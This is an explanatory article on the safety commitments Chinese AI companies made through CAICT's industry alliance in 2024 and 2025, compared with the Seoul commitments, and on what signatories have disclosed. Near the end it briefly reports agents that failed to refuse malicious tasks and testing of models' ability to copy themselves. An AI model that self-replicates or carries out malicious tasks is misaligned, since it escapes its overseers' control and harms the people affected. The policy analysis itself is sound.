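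## What did Chinese companies promise through CAICT's alliance, and what have they done?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised through the AIIA to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks and do safety research. They did not promise to hold back a model whose risks they can't control, although another group of companies had promised this in Seoul seven months earlier. Most of the Chinese signatories have since described their safety work publicly, but only in general terms, and there is little outside evidence of how well they have kept their promises.

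### Who signed and who didn't

CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), and the companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Six of the first signatories are large technology companies or their offshoots: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business). Four are start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others are the AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. An English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology.

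According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), five more companies had signed by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the equipment maker ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. The signatories are a tiny share of the alliance's members, but they include most of China's leading AI developers.

The most prominent developer missing is Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Baichuan is also missing, although its chief executive had told a Beijing conference in June 2024 that human-level general AI could cause human extinction, and compared it to nuclear bombs. Neither company's reasons are public, and their absence doesn't show that they refused.

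### The six promises

Under the first promise, each company agrees to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risk throughout a model's development and use. It also agrees to define "realistic" risk baselines (the Chinese is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs") and to take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model openly. Each company decides for itself what is realistic or appropriate, and it doesn't have to publish the baselines.

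The second promise is to test models, including by red teaming, before the company releases or updates them. This is one of the stricter promises because a company that tests only after release has broken it. For large models, companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly fields where they hope to sell products. The promise doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results or delay a release because of them.

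The third and fourth promises are the most concrete. To protect data, companies will check training data for poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples. They will also encrypt operational data, limit who can see it, and stop models from revealing business secrets or users' files. To protect infrastructure, they will monitor their hardware and software, run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and prepare an incident plan with clear responsibilities. Much of this is normal cybersecurity practice, and many signatories probably did it already.

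The fifth promise is transparency. Companies promise to disclose their safety measures and explain a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. They also promise to inform the public of potential risks, but they may do so in a service agreement, which few users read.

The sixth promise is to research the risks of frontier applications, such as agents and AI-controlled robots, and to share the findings. The risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last of these is the closest the companies came to addressing loss of control, and they promised only to study it. None of the six promises has a deadline.

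### How the promises compare with Seoul

The Seoul commitments came out of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The two sets of promises overlap on testing, transparency and research but differ on what a company must do about a severe risk.

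| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own "realistic" baselines | Each company defines when a severe risk becomes intolerable |
| Safety framework | Companies disclose safety measures but need not publish a framework | Companies publish a framework |
| Holding back a model | No promise | No development or deployment if a company can't keep risks below its thresholds |
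| Testing | Red teaming before release or update | Red teaming for severe threats |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limits and potential risks | Capabilities and limits |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on both | Less detailed |

The first three rows of the table describe a single procedure. A Seoul signatory decides in advance what would be too dangerous, such as a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The company publishes this limit in its framework and assesses its models against it. If a model exceeds the limit and no safeguard brings the risk back below it, the company has promised to stop. A company bound only by the Chinese text could find the same danger, record it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the six promises.

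The difference is smaller than it looks, because Seoul signatories also choose their own thresholds and face no penalty for ignoring them. Before launching a public chatbot or image generator, Chinese companies must also give regulators access to the model and get approval from both provincial and national authorities. Concordia AI counted 302 approved systems by the end of 2024. The Chinese government can therefore already keep a product off the market, but its tests mainly cover forbidden content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns. A model could pass them and still be able to help with a serious attack.

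Three Chinese companies have signed both texts. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated the list of signatories days before the Paris summit. Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI joined in the same update, which brought the total to 20. CAICT gave the same total for September 2025, so it seems no other Chinese company had signed by then.

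### Are the two sets of promises converging?

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) argued that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The two share several promises and some identical wording. He also saw a pattern of China launching its own version of an idea before accepting the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

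Singer added that the alliance's promises may be an early sign of future law. He said recommendations and a pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the weak enforcement of the 2024 text would matter less, because the state could make parts of it compulsory.

He also acknowledged the main differences. The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure and included a line on open-source models, where China is especially competitive. The Seoul text centres on red lines for severe risks. Singer suggested that Chinese officials might find red lines too restrictive while trying to show companies that they welcome AI after an earlier crackdown on the technology industry.

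I'd be cautious about his claim that both groups promised red teaming to identify severe threats, since the Chinese promise names none.

He had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but Alibaba and DeepSeek still hadn't signed by November 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a check by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The companies have converged much more on the easier promises than on the one that could prevent them from launching a product.

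CAICT knows about the stricter approach. In its January 2026 report, it advises developers to set criteria for acceptable frontier risk and cites OpenAI's safety framework, which covers dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its Chinese example of setting limits is Alibaba, whose compliance points are personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. The report's summary of the Seoul commitments includes only a promise to complete certain tests before release and leaves out the thresholds.

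### What companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT soon asked signatories to explain, by 15 March 2025, how they were carrying out their promises, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about the promises, even though it couldn't enforce them.

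In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their work, and CAICT and the AIIA published 43 practices on a new website. The practices cover team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. If each practice came from a single company, the companies disclosed an average of fewer than three each, for six promises. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and of little help in understanding what any individual company does.

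CAICT's January 2026 report doesn't name the 18 companies, so it is unclear which signatories had disclosed nothing and whether DeepSeek had disclosed anything.

The report describes some signatories' practices, though it doesn't label them as July disclosures. iFlytek, for example, audits its code and runs penetration tests on its model-training platform, the interfaces customers use to access its models, and the administrators' web pages. It looks for flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. It also checks whether users can exceed their permissions or call a model without authorisation.

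This fits the fourth promise, on infrastructure. But iFlytek also promised to test regularly, to assign responsibility for incidents and to improve its systems afterwards. CAICT doesn't report how often the company tests, how many flaws it has found, how quickly it fixes them or who is responsible when something goes wrong. Outsiders can therefore tell that iFlytek does relevant work, but not whether it has kept the promise.

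The other examples have similar gaps. China Mobile has issued company guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure and services, which fits the first promise, and Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety. CAICT doesn't report a risk baseline for China Mobile or Tencent, or any case in which one of these companies delayed or changed a model because of a safety test.

### Was there a second round?

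On 26 July 2025, CAICT led the release of the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers treated it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". The opposing view is that the Framework was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet.

The document doesn't fully support either reading. It has the same form as the 2024 text, with seven promises instead of six and no tasks or dates, so it isn't a work plan. It is labelled a "code of conduct", but the members of CnAISDA launched it, and the version CAICT published doesn't list DeepSeek or any other company as a signatory.

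The work plan is in CAICT's accompanying announcement, in which it says it will work with signatories to implement the Framework through disclosure and testing. That may be how the two readings arose. Concordia AI's account also suggests that DeepSeek didn't withdraw, since it describes the five new signatories as joining the original 17. The claim that DeepSeek didn't sign the second version is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest in safety.

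The changes to the text matter more. The first five promises stayed the same. In the sixth, companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". CAICT didn't define these scenarios, but Yu Xiaohui, then its president, warned at the same session about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, sharing experience of managing risk, and educating the public about AI.

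The revision also removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". Concordia AI thought the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety overall. That is fair for misuse, but the text on loss of control became weaker. The Framework still contained no promise to publish a safety framework or hold back a dangerous model.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by the AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

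### Have the companies kept their promises?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of CAICT or the AIIA penalising or expelling a signatory. In its January 2026 report, CAICT still described testing to confirm companies' disclosures as future work.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all signed, but CAICT rated most of their models as medium or high risk in its coding test of July 2025, the same month as the disclosures. This shows that signing is a poor guide to how safe a company's models are, though it doesn't prove that the three companies broke a promise, because they had agreed to test their models, not to reach a particular score.

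Early in 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The finding could be relevant to the phone makers Honor and Vivo, but CAICT published the results without naming companies.

DeepSeek may have done more than it has disclosed. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (Chow, 2025) cites one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who said the company had tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. The source didn't make clear which models DeepSeek had tested, and the company didn't publish the results or respond to a request for comment. If the source is right, DeepSeek went beyond the areas listed in the testing promise but did little for transparency.

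AI Frontiers reported in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. But in November the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu had published a safety framework and was still implementing it, the same status it gave OpenAI. Both accounts can be true if a commitment counts as fulfilled only when the work is finished.

In a broader comparison a month later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind the top three companies. Meta and xAI were in the same lower group, so the gap is not simply between Chinese and American companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five American companies with fuller frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

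Chinese companies took some more visible steps in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, though a staged release isn't a request in either Chinese text, and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. It is hard to credit the AIIA's commitments for these steps, because Zhipu had also signed in Seoul, and Moonshot, which wasn't among the AIIA's 22 signatories, limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks that same October.
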